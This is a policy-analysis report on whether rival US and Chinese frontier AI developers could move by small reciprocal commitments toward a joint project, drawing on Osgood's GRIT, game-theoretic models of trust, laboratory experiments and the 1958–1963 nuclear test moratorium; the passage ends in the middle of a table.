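# Small reciprocal commitments as a path to joint frontier AI development

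## What it would mean for AI rivals to move from racing to a joint project by small steps

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems of the day and the work of building their successors. At the end of 2026, companies in the United States and China are developing it in separate, competing projects, and their governments are also rivals. Some researchers and company employees want the rivals to slow down together, and a few want them to go further and build the most advanced systems in one shared project.

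One suggested route to a joint project is a series of small reciprocal commitments. One side takes a limited step, and the other responds with a comparable one before either takes a larger one. Psychologists and arms-control scholars developed this idea for the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

### The rivals and why they keep going

The leading AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It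 also says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

Their request is modest. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. The statement does not mention a joint project. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

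For governments, the argument against slowing down is military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the American version in order to criticize it. In that version, the first state to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the United States must build it first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI. A Chinese government that also believed ASI would be decisive would have the same reason to keep going. Katzke and Futerman think it might even consider a limited attack on American data centers before such a project could succeed.

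Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), disagree about whether slowing down would make anyone safer. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the damage could grow as the systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable. A sequence of small steps could include both information exchanges to address Kreps's concern and limits on speed to address Brundage's.

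### From talking to one project

Pooled development means that rivals build frontier AI in one project, sharing computing power, staff, results and control, instead of racing separately. An alliance of one camp against the other would not count, and neither would an agreement to stop development. Katzke and Futerman mention a single international project and a global moratorium as the most far-reaching proposals for cooperation so far. Unlike a moratorium, a pooled project would require companies to give up their secrets.

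Several arrangements lie between today's race and a project of that kind. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they require of each side.

| Rung | What a step might look like | If one side pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Regular meetings of officials or safety staff | The meetings stop and little is lost |
| Warning of incidents | Telling a rival about a dangerous malfunction or a theft | The warnings stop; earlier ones gave little away |
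| Sharing safety findings | Passing on test methods and results | The rival keeps what it has learned |
| Outside inspection | Letting outsiders examine models, records or data centers | The inspectors leave, with what they know |
| Limits on pace | Capping the computing power that goes into training | Training resumes at once, but lost time does not come back |
| Shared facilities | Running a data center together | The host may keep the machines, and staff know each other's methods |
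| One project | Merging staff, computing power and control | Each side leaves with the other's technical secrets |

Early commitments are easy to end, since a company can resume training the day after a cap lapses. Sharing is harder to reverse, because a company cannot make a rival forget a training method or return every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Katzke and Futerman, writing about theft, observe that stolen weights could let a rival close a technological gap rapidly and at minimal cost. Weights shared voluntarily would do the same. The leading party would therefore lose its lead when it shared them, and could not use that lead afterwards to punish a partner who cheated.

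The steps are also uneven. Limiting the pace of development is a bigger sacrifice than sharing safety findings, but it is easier to undo. Inspection is a much bigger step than those before it, because civilian and military uses of AI are so closely intertwined. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that monitoring AI would intrude on states' military and economic secrets. States would therefore need a fair amount of trust in each other before they accepted inspections meant to build it.

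### Two models of the race

Game theory offers two simple descriptions of the rivals' situation, and they lead to different expectations about small steps. In the tables below, each side either holds back or races. A side defects if it exploits the other's restraint by racing while the other holds back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better, and the values are only illustrative.

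The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 10 they would get if both held back. If they play only once, reassurance doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

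In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, one payoff is different. The numbers here are Katzke and Futerman's:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing against a restrained rival now brings 2 instead of 12. A would rather hold back if B does, and races only out of fear that B will. If A believes B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives A an average of 10*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11%. If the reward for racing alone increases from 2 to 9, the threshold rises to 50%. At 10 no degree of confidence is enough, and above 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

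Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma because even the winner risks war with a frightened rival, loss of control over the system, and a concentration of power that liberal democracy might not survive. They also show how fear can drive a state to race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that China will build one if Washington does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Washington would then choose to build. An assurance that lowered the 20% to below 10% would reverse that decision.

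The argument depends on what decision-makers believe. A government that thinks the dangers are slight, or the prize enormous, sees a payoff much closer to 12 than to 2. If the two sides' beliefs differ, one may be in a trust dilemma while the other is in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies complicate the argument further because they compete for customers and revenue, while Katzke and Futerman's reasoning concerns states determined to survive.

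Both tables also cover only the choice between racing and restraint, not pooled development. In a joint project, a partner could defect after receiving the other side's secrets, when it would probably gain the most from doing so. Two rivals might well face a trust dilemma in the early steps and a prisoner's dilemma in the last steps before a joint project.

### Osgood's method

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, observed that an arms race is a series of unilateral steps, each of which provokes a response. He thought rivals could de-escalate in the same way. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported a talk in which he described a unilateral initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side." One of his examples was to make the American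 early-warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first. He insisted that words would be misunderstood until actions clarified them.

His 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, developed the idea into a method called GRIT, for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction. As a procedure it runs roughly as follows:

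1. Announce publicly that a series of steps is coming and that its purpose is to reduce tension.
2. Take a small first step, as announced and on schedule.
3. Invite the rival to answer in some form, without demanding an answer or prescribing one.
4. Choose steps that the rival can check.
5. Keep the ability to retaliate if the rival exploits a step.
6. When an answer comes, match it and take a somewhat larger step. If none comes, continue for a while at low risk.

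Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six ground rules from the book. They cover the announcement, the invitation, risks that grow only as the opponent reciprocates, and persistence even if the opponent doesn't respond at first. They also call for cultural, scientific, economic and legal initiatives alongside disarmament. The six rules don't include checking or retaliation, which both appear in later accounts of the method. Osgood's own 1980 version has ten criteria. The nonproliferation scholar Sarah Bidgood notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* that this version puts much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) programmed GRIT as a strategy for a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, with a general statement of intent, an announcement of its choices and some retaliation against exploitation.

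GRIT differs from unilateral disarmament, in which one side rapidly dismantles its whole arsenal and trusts the other to follow. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz made this distinction in his 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, describing an initiative as small enough for the other side to match. But he doubted that initiatives would work. He argued that Cold War competition had become useful in domestic politics and that arms workers' jobs depended on it, so neither government was free to respond rationally.

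The strategy most similar to GRIT is tit for tat, a strategy from game theory that starts with cooperation and then copies the other side's last move. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, compare the two with an example. A government using GRIT takes 50 warheads off its missiles, says that it plans to remove more, lets satellites observe the removal and invites the rival to do something similar. A government using tit for tat removes the same 50 warheads and tells the press, but it issues no invitation and takes no further step until the rival has acted. The government using GRIT waits longer for a response and is slower to retaliate. A third strategy, conditional reciprocity, uses a conditional commitment, which is a promise that binds only if the other side does a stated thing. For example, a government might promise to remove 100 warheads if its rival does the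 same.

With a negotiated treaty, the sides agree on all the terms before either acts. The treaty is legally binding, specifies what each side must do, and usually includes verification, the means of checking that the other side complies. This process is slow. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. When Bunn and Holloway wrote in February 1998, the START II treaty on strategic nuclear arms had been before the Russian parliament since June 1995. They saw informal steps as a way to make progress in the meantime, and thought a later treaty could write those steps into law.

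Their evidence on which strategy works best is mixed. The quantitative studies they cite found GRIT much more effective than tit for tat, since a single gesture without a request rarely overcame the inertia of the rival's bureaucracy, but their own review of Cold War cases favored conditional reciprocity. Bidgood, drawing on the international-relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, raises a more serious problem for small steps meant to end in a joint project. The temptation to cheat grows with each round, and nothing in GRIT guarantees that a partner who was reliable at low stakes will stay reliable at higher ones.

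### What to ask of each case

Rivals have tried to cooperate by small steps on nuclear weapons, climate policy and space, and since September 2026 the leading AI companies have begun to exchange small commitments too. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them comparable.

- **How large was the step?** A promise to do what a party had already planned costs nothing and reveals little about its intentions.
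- **Could the other side check it?** If not, an honest step and a false one look alike.
- **Could the party that took it reverse it?** Reversible steps are safer to offer, though they also commit a party to less.
- **Did the other side answer, and with something comparable?** Two rivals sometimes do similar things at the same time for reasons of their own.
- **Where did the sequence stop?** Many exchanges of small steps have produced a hotline or a treaty and gone no further. They are evidence that the lower rungs hold, but pooled development needs a sequence that continues past the point where the parties can take back what they have given.

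## When starting small builds trust and when it cannot

A sequence of commitments continues only as long as each side expects to gain more by keeping its word than by breaking it. Economists and political scientists have modeled these conditions and found that two trustworthy rivals can use small steps to recognize each other. But small steps cannot stabilize a final arrangement in which one side would gain by cheating, and an untrustworthy rival can easily copy a gesture that requires almost no sacrifice.

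### When cheating does not pay

Suppose two rivals deal with each other over many periods, such as months or years. Each gets a reward *a* in every period in which both keep their commitments. A side that cheats gets a different reward, *d*, each period until the other side notices. Cooperation then ends for good and both get 0. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future matters. At δ = 0.9, a reward due next period is worth 90% of the same reward today. A company that may run out of money next year has a low δ, and so does a government that expects to lose the next election.

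If the victim discovers the breach after one period, a cheat gets *d* once and nothing more. A side that always keeps its commitments gets *a* + δ*a* + δ²*a* and so on, which adds up to *a*/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if this sum is at least *d*, and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ 1 − *a*/*d*

With *a* = 2 and *d* = 3, the threshold is 1/3, so even impatient rivals would cooperate. If *d* is smaller than *a*, as in a trust dilemma, the condition holds for every δ, and only fear that the other side will defect can prevent cooperation.

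Discovery often takes longer than one period. The detection lag, *L*, is the number of periods between a breach and its discovery. A cheat collects *d* in each of them, which is worth *d*(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) today, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ 1 − *a*/*d*

The table shows the effect of the lag when *a* = 2, *d* = 3 and δ = 0.9.

| Periods before discovery | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the commitment |
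|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 11 | 20.6 | 20 |

A lag of ten periods before the other side discovers a breach is just short enough to deter cheating. A bigger prize requires faster discovery. If *d* is 10, the other side has to discover the breach within two periods, and if *d* is above 20, discovery after one period is too late.

Assuming that a cheat gets 0 after discovery makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it may be, because a cheat may keep part of what it won. Let *w* be what it gets in each period after the other side finds out. Cooperation then holds only if *a* ≥ (1 − δ^L)*d* + δ^L*w*. When *d* is larger than *a* and *w* is at least as large as *a*, no detection is fast enough to sustain cooperation. A rival that turned a short head start into a lasting lead would be in this position.

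### Rising stakes and the last step

Small steps that grow into larger ones make cooperation easier to sustain, because later rewards are larger than present ones. Suppose that *a* and *d* both grow by a factor *g* in every period, and that discovering cheating takes one period. Cooperation then requires δ*g* ≥ 1 − *a*/*d*. At constant stakes, a side with δ = 0.3 would cheat when *a* = 2 and *d* = 3, since its δ is below 1/3. If the stakes grow by 20% per period, δ*g* is 0.36, and the same side cooperates.

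But the stakes cannot keep growing forever, and when they stop, this side faces constant stakes again and cheats. The final level of cooperation therefore has to satisfy the condition by itself, with its own reward, temptation and detection lag. A long record of kept promises is not part of the formula. It may change what one side believes about the other, but it does not change what the other would gain by cheating now.

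A decisive last step can also undermine the steps before it. Suppose both sides know that whoever cheats at the last step will win outright, and that each will therefore try. At the step before, neither side then has any future cooperation to protect. If both would gain by cheating there too, both will cheat, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. The economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas mention a case of this in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002). When two players contribute to a project over a fixed number of periods, with no bonus for finishing it, each player's best choice in the final period is to contribute nothing. The same is then true of each earlier period, so neither player ever contributes.

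This argument holds only if both sides know which step is the last, reason all the way back from it, and cannot decline it and stay where they are. If rivals could stop permanently at outside inspection and limits on pace, they would still have that arrangement to lose, so their earlier steps could hold even if neither would ever agree to merge. The unravelling also stops if the last step is a trust dilemma, because then neither side wants to cheat once it is confident that the other won't.

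Another remedy is to promise the last step in advance. Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, lets each of two players commit to paying a certain amount once that amount would complete the project. Samejima argues that this promise also benefits the player who makes it. However, no court can hold rival states to such a promise.

### Telling a trustworthy partner from a patient cheat

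The calculations so far assume that each side knows what the other would gain by cheating. Advocates of small steps are usually concerned with a different problem, that a government or company does not know whether its rival is trustworthy. A small first step might then work as a screening device, a test that trustworthy and untrustworthy partners respond to differently. The economist Joel Watson studied such partnerships in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999). In his model, two partners jointly decide how much is at stake, and each then chooses over time whether to cooperate or betray the other.

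A numerical example shows why starting small is attractive. Suppose a partner is trustworthy with probability 0.5. At full stakes, a trustworthy partner brings a gain of 4 and a cheat brings a loss of 6. Starting at full stakes has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so a sensible party refuses. Now suppose the party first takes a step at one tenth of the stakes. A trustworthy partner cooperates, which brings 0.4 now and 4 at full stakes afterwards. A cheat causes a loss of 0.6 and is exposed, and the relationship ends. Starting small has an expected value of 0.5 × 4.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9.

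Partners who trust each other less should take a smaller first step. If only one partner in ten is trustworthy, starting at one tenth of the stakes loses 0.1 on average, but starting at one twentieth gains 0.15. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) proves a similar general result, that trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start low and grow, and it quickly becomes clear which partners are trustworthy.

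The figure of 1.9 assumes that a cheat will defect on the small first step. A patient cheat would reciprocate that step and wait, because it can take ten times as much later. The honest party would then gain 0.4, learn nothing about the other side, and go on to a gamble worth −1, for a total of −0.6. Bidgood raised this problem about GRIT, and making the first step smaller makes it worse.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed that a step is informative only if it is a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy party would lose too much by imitating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In his two-round model, benign players have the payoffs of a trust dilemma and hostile players have those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both kinds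 lose equally when a partner exploits them. Only hostile players gain by exploiting a partner, so when they cooperate they give up an opportunity that a benign player doesn't want.

The first round therefore has to be important enough that a hostile player will not pass up the chance to cheat, but not so important that a benign player is afraid to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this model with payoffs that let us calculate how large the first round must be. In the second round, a benign player gets $1 when both players cooperate and $0.67 for exploiting a partner who cooperates. A hostile player gets $0.67 when both cooperate and $1 for exploiting. Either type gets $0.33 when both players defect, and nothing for cooperating when the other defects. The first-round payoffs are these amounts multiplied by α.

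A hostile player who cheats in the first round gains α/3 dollars, whatever the partner does. One who waits can still exploit a benign partner in the second round, which would bring two-thirds of a dollar more than joint defection. If the partner is benign with probability *t*, cheating in the first round is better only when α is at least 2*t*. When *t* is below one half, a benign player will risk cooperating in the first round only if α is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). When *t* is one half or more, a benign player will cooperate at any α. The next table gives the resulting range of α.

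| Chance that the partner is benign | Smallest first round that exposes a hostile player | Largest first round that a benign player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% of the second | 25% of the second |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 33% | 67% | 200% |
| 50% | 100% | No limit |

A suitable first round exists at every level of trust, as Kydd argued, but the range of suitable sizes is very narrow when trust is low, so the parties could easily miss it. The first round is also rarely small compared with what follows. With these payoffs, a step at one tenth of the later stakes would expose a hostile player only if at most one partner in twenty were benign. Hostile players have more reason to wait when benign partners are common, because they are more likely to find a victim in the second round.

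*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) reached a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that some people cooperate on principle as long as the other player is likely enough to do the same. Two players played a prisoner's dilemma twice and could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. Starting small encourages cooperation in this setting if the second round is larger than the first, but not too much larger, so a token first step followed by a very large second one would not meet the condition.

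Osgood wanted first steps to be safe for the side that takes them. Kydd's model gives a reason to worry about steps that are too safe, since a hostile government could match them for years while giving up little. A harmless exchange can still show that a channel works and that the other side understood the invitation, but it is weak evidence of how the other side would behave if it could win something important.

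### Steps that nobody can take back

The formulas at the beginning of this section assume that a side can respond to cheating by returning to the race. It can do so after agreeing to limit its pace, but not after sharing secrets. Lockwood and Thomas studied the extreme case, in which neither of two players can ever reduce its level of cooperation. This protects each player from losing what its partner has already given, but it also means that a player can punish its partner only by not increasing its own cooperation.

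The players cannot go straight to full cooperation. If they did, neither would have anything left to withhold, and each would do better by letting the other cooperate alone. They have to proceed gradually, because each takes a step only to get the other to take the next one.

In one example, a player's payoff in each period is the partner's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Both would do best if both chose level 1. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the best path they can sustain begins at 0.4 and continues with 0.5, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62. The increases keep shrinking, and the level approaches 0.8 without reaching it. At 0.8, a small step lowers a player's payoff by 0.8 per unit, while the partner's next step arrives one period later and is worth exactly 0.8 per unit today. Above that level, a player would lose more from a step than it would gain from the partner's response.

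Stopping short does little harm in this example. At 0.8, each player gets 0.48 per period, compared with 0.5 at full cooperation, and more patient players get even closer to 0.5. The loss is much larger if a large part of the benefit comes only at full cooperation. Lockwood and Thomas describe a variant in which a player's benefit jumps when the partner reaches full cooperation. However patient the players are, they never reach it, because nobody has a further step to offer in return for the last one. Their average payoff approaches 0.5, although 1.5 was available.

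Economists found a related problem in joint projects. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns contributing until a project is complete. Neither can recover a contribution. In this model, some projects that would benefit both partners remain unfinished. When neither partner would want to complete the project alone, neither contributes anything.

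Marx and Matthews (2000) reached a more hopeful result for partners who contribute at the same time. In the two-player version that Lockwood and Thomas analyze, each unit costs its contributor 1 and brings both players a benefit λ, which is between 0.5 and 1. With no fixed end date and no bonus for finishing, the partners contribute if the discount factor δ is above (1 − λ)/λ, and otherwise they give nothing. For λ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, each partner can begin with about 26% of its share, and each later contribution is about 74% of the one before, so the total gets ever closer to the target.

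A completion bonus helps in this model because the player who makes the last contribution also receives the bonus. Suppose the project still needs 10 units and the bonus is 5. Contributing all 10 brings a player 6 in ordinary benefits plus the bonus. This total of 11 exceeds the 10 contributed, so the player will finish the project whatever the partner does. In the variant where the players never finish, a player's last step benefits only the partner.

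For rival AI developers, whether a company benefits from its own contribution matters more than the number of steps. A company would have little reason to complete an exchange of its best training methods if only the recipient gained, but it might want to if sharing them gave it a stake in something it could not have built alone. We cannot tell from the theoretical models which case is closer to pooled development.

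### Promises that take effect together

If nobody wants to go first, the parties can make each commitment conditional on the others. Admati and Perry compared their alternating game with a "subscription game", in which partners pay only if their combined commitments cover the project's cost. The outcome of the subscription game is efficient, and no partner risks paying for something that never gets built.

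Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, developed a simple version for groups, in which each member offers to contribute if at least a certain number of people do. An earlier experiment, Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, shows how it works. In groups of five, every player receives 10 points per period and either keeps them or puts them into a group project. Each point in the project pays 0.6 points to every member. If all five contribute, each gets 30 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 10. But an individual always earns more by keeping the points. For example, if the other four contribute, a player who doesn't gets 34.

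Under the conditional rule, each player names the number of others who must contribute. A computer then selects the largest set of contributors whose conditions are all met. In a group of five, if every player names four, everyone contributes. If three players name two, one names four and the last refuses, only the first three contribute. A player who chooses the condition carefully can never lose by making an offer.

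Reischmann ran the experiment at Heidelberg University with 195 participants, mainly students, over 20 periods. Fifteen groups knew that all members benefited equally, and in 24 others some members might not benefit at all. In both settings the conditional rule produced significantly higher contributions than ordinary voluntary giving, and most of the difference appeared in the last ten periods. A later version lets participants offer specific amounts instead of all or nothing. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) found in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* that when participants had complete information, almost 80% of its outcomes were efficient, meaning no player could have done better without another doing worse.

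Other experiments suggest that the fear of contributing alone is a large part of the problem. *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) describes 1994 studies by Chen and Komorita in which players made pledges before contributing. Contributions reached as much as 73% of what players had when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, but were 36% when it bound only the person who made it.

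Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues apply the idea to states in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023). They propose that each country pass a law stating how its own action will depend on what the others do. In their example, country A offers to cut one gigaton of carbon a year for every two cut worldwide, up to ten. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut eight if the worldwide total reaches 30. The offers add up to 34, so all the conditions hold, and the four cuts become binding without a treaty.

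Heitzig and colleagues' proposal challenges the idea of starting small. They argue that rational countries could use such laws to reach the best outcome from the beginning, without gradually raising their ambition. If promises bind, the parties do not need to test each other first. Heitzig and colleagues also warn that a country that has already acted unconditionally may be at a disadvantage because it has less left to offer, and this is a drawback of Osgood's unilateral initiatives.

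But the mechanism depends on binding promises. A computer enforced the outcome in the Heidelberg experiment, and Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations. They accept that weakly binding laws would need monitoring and possibly sanctions, as a treaty would. In their tests on a simple game, learning algorithms using the mechanism did significantly better than those without negotiations, but did not reach the best equilibria, as the theory predicts they should. Tests in a fuller model of the climate and economy were inconclusive.

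A conditional commitment solves the problem of who goes first, but it does nothing to prevent cheating after both sides have started. The gain from cheating and the time it takes to detect it matter as much as before. Rivals who cannot enforce a large promise may still have to begin with a small one they can check.

### What laboratory tests have found

Psychologists, including Lindskold and Collins, tested GRIT directly by having people play against a scripted opponent. Svenn Lindskold also reviewed research on GRIT and conciliatory acts for *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978. Using a scripted opponent is a good way to measure how people respond to GRIT. But it can't show whether a government would begin a series of conciliatory steps, or continue after one went unanswered, because the experiments leave out the legislature or army to which a government must defend its choices.

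Kurzban and colleagues tested gradual commitment with real players on both sides. They started from an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people would each give a large sum to the Red Cross, but only if the other does. Schelling proposed that they take turns giving small amounts, so that neither has ever given much more than the other. Osgood's method and the "raise the stakes" strategy that Roberts and Sherratt modeled in 1998 follow the same logic.

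In the first of two experiments, 50 students at the University of Arizona played ten 90-second rounds in groups of five. Each student had 50 tokens per round and could move them, one at a time, into a group account. For each token in the account, every member of the group received a third of a token. In half of the groups, players could take tokens back before the round ended. In the other half they could only add more, so each token they contributed was a small, irreversible commitment.

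Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but their trends did. Contributions fell over the ten rounds when players could take tokens back, and stayed fairly stable when they could not. Some players who could take tokens back left large sums in the group account until the last few seconds and then hurriedly removed them. Kurzban and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to get others to contribute. The behavior also illustrates why a reversible gesture is weak evidence of good intentions.

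In the second experiment, with 100 other students, players saw only one number, which was either the highest or the lowest current contribution in their group. Contributions rose over time only when players saw the lowest one and could not take tokens back. In that condition, three of the five groups reached between 60% and 100% of the maximum in the later rounds, with players typically staying about one token above the minimum. The other two groups fell to less than 10%. In one of those, a player who gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds explained that giving nothing was the dominant strategy.

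Small steps helped most when everyone could verify the least cooperative member's contribution. But the same information also allowed one persistent free rider to stop the whole group. With only five groups per condition, the experiment is too small to establish how often that would happen.

Yoder and Haynes ran a much larger test of Kydd's model, with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. The computer paired them at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After seeing their partner's first move, players guessed the partner's type and earned $0.50 if they were correct.

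The results were in the direction Kydd's model predicts. When the first round was worth only a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60% of all cooperative moves, so cooperation was a poor guide to a player's type. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85%, but many of them were too cautious to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best when the first round was of intermediate size.

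Benign pairs still had a low success rate. The model predicts that they will always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. But even with the best size of first round, they did so just over 40% of the time on average across the three levels of trust. With high initial trust, the best figure was 54%. When initial trust was low, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. This contradicts Kydd's claim that benign states can reassure each other no matter how little they trust each other at first.

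Excessive suspicion explains part of the shortfall, since a sound costly signal can still fail if the person who receives it expects the worst. Benign players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating would have served them better. Those who defected were also slower to trust a partner who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated.

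It is uncertain how far any of this applies to governments and companies. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of one change, such as making contributions irreversible, because researchers control everything else. Yoder and Haynes argue that students are, if anything, a hard test for a theory of rational behavior. If officials reason more carefully, the model's predictions may fit them better than they fit students. But research on political leaders has found plenty of bias, and one study that Yoder and Haynes cite found that military officers and students make significantly different choices in the same scenarios.

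The setting probably matters more than who the players are. Players in these experiments knew the payoffs and usually saw at once what the others had done. A government deciding whether to trust a rival over AI would have to estimate the payoffs and might discover a breach only after months. It would also need its legislature, army and companies to accept the decision. Experiments on climate pledges are closer to a real negotiation, but they too use modest sums. In Yoder and Haynes's second round, a benign player who trusted a hostile partner got nothing instead of 33 cents, and then played the next game with someone new.

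## Nuclear testing from the 1958 moratorium to the 1963 test ban

Between 1958 and 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried twice to limit nuclear testing by reciprocating each other's steps. The first attempt was an informal pause that neither side could fully verify, and it collapsed after almost three years. The second began with a speech and led to a signed treaty eight weeks later. Supporters of GRIT cite this second attempt as a real example of the method, carried out by governments that had to satisfy armies, allies and legislatures.

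### A pause that nobody could check

By 1958, fallout from nuclear tests had become a political problem. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, to radioactive debris. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents.

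On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviets gave up little by stopping, since they had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick and went ahead with the American tests, but he also proposed that scientists from both sides study how to detect violations. The scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site.

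The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower committed the United States to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried to test before talks on a permanent ban opened on October 31. The United States alone carried out at least 54 tests in September and October.

The pause then held, although its terms became vaguer. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but said it would continue to refrain voluntarily. The control posts did not exist, because the two sides still disagreed about them. In April 1961 the new president, John F. Kennedy, and his advisers discussed whether the Soviets were cheating. The CIA director, Allen Dulles, told them it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence detected a small Soviet test. Some in the military charged that the Soviets were already testing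 in secret, and a scientific panel that summer could not settle the question. The pause did little to build trust even while it lasted, because Washington had little way to tell whether the Soviets were observing it.

On August 31, 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded on September 3 by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests, which each country would monitor with its own equipment. After a third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful in history, and in April 1962 the United States began testing in the atmosphere again. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Moore found in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the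 Arms Race, 1961–1962* that the British government agreed very reluctantly to test in partnership with the Americans.

The Soviet breach of the moratorium made later promises harder to believe. Kennedy complained in an interview with the Soviet newspaper Izvestia that Moscow had prepared its tests while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Harvard Crimson's *Read All About It* (1961) welcomed the chance for Soviet readers to learn this. Secretary of State Dean Rusk later refused to suspend testing again before there was a treaty. He argued that this was only fair after the Soviet breach, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

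Kennedy had not been firmly committed to the pause either. In July 1961 he had approved preparations for tests in 1962 or later, and in early August he told his advisers that the United States clearly should resume testing "fairly soon." The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said that his country had resumed because the Americans were ahead in weapons development and it could not let them keep that advantage. American advisers also thought that the United States was ahead. Because the pause preserved the American lead, the Soviet Union had more reason to end it. AI rivals would face the same problem if they limited their pace while one of them had a clear lead.

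### Arguing over the number of inspections

Atmospheric tests can be detected from far away, but an underground test produces a seismic signal that may be hard to distinguish from that of a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained signals each year. The Soviet Union at first demanded a veto over inspections. After it dropped this demand, the two countries argued over how many visits it would allow.

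| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
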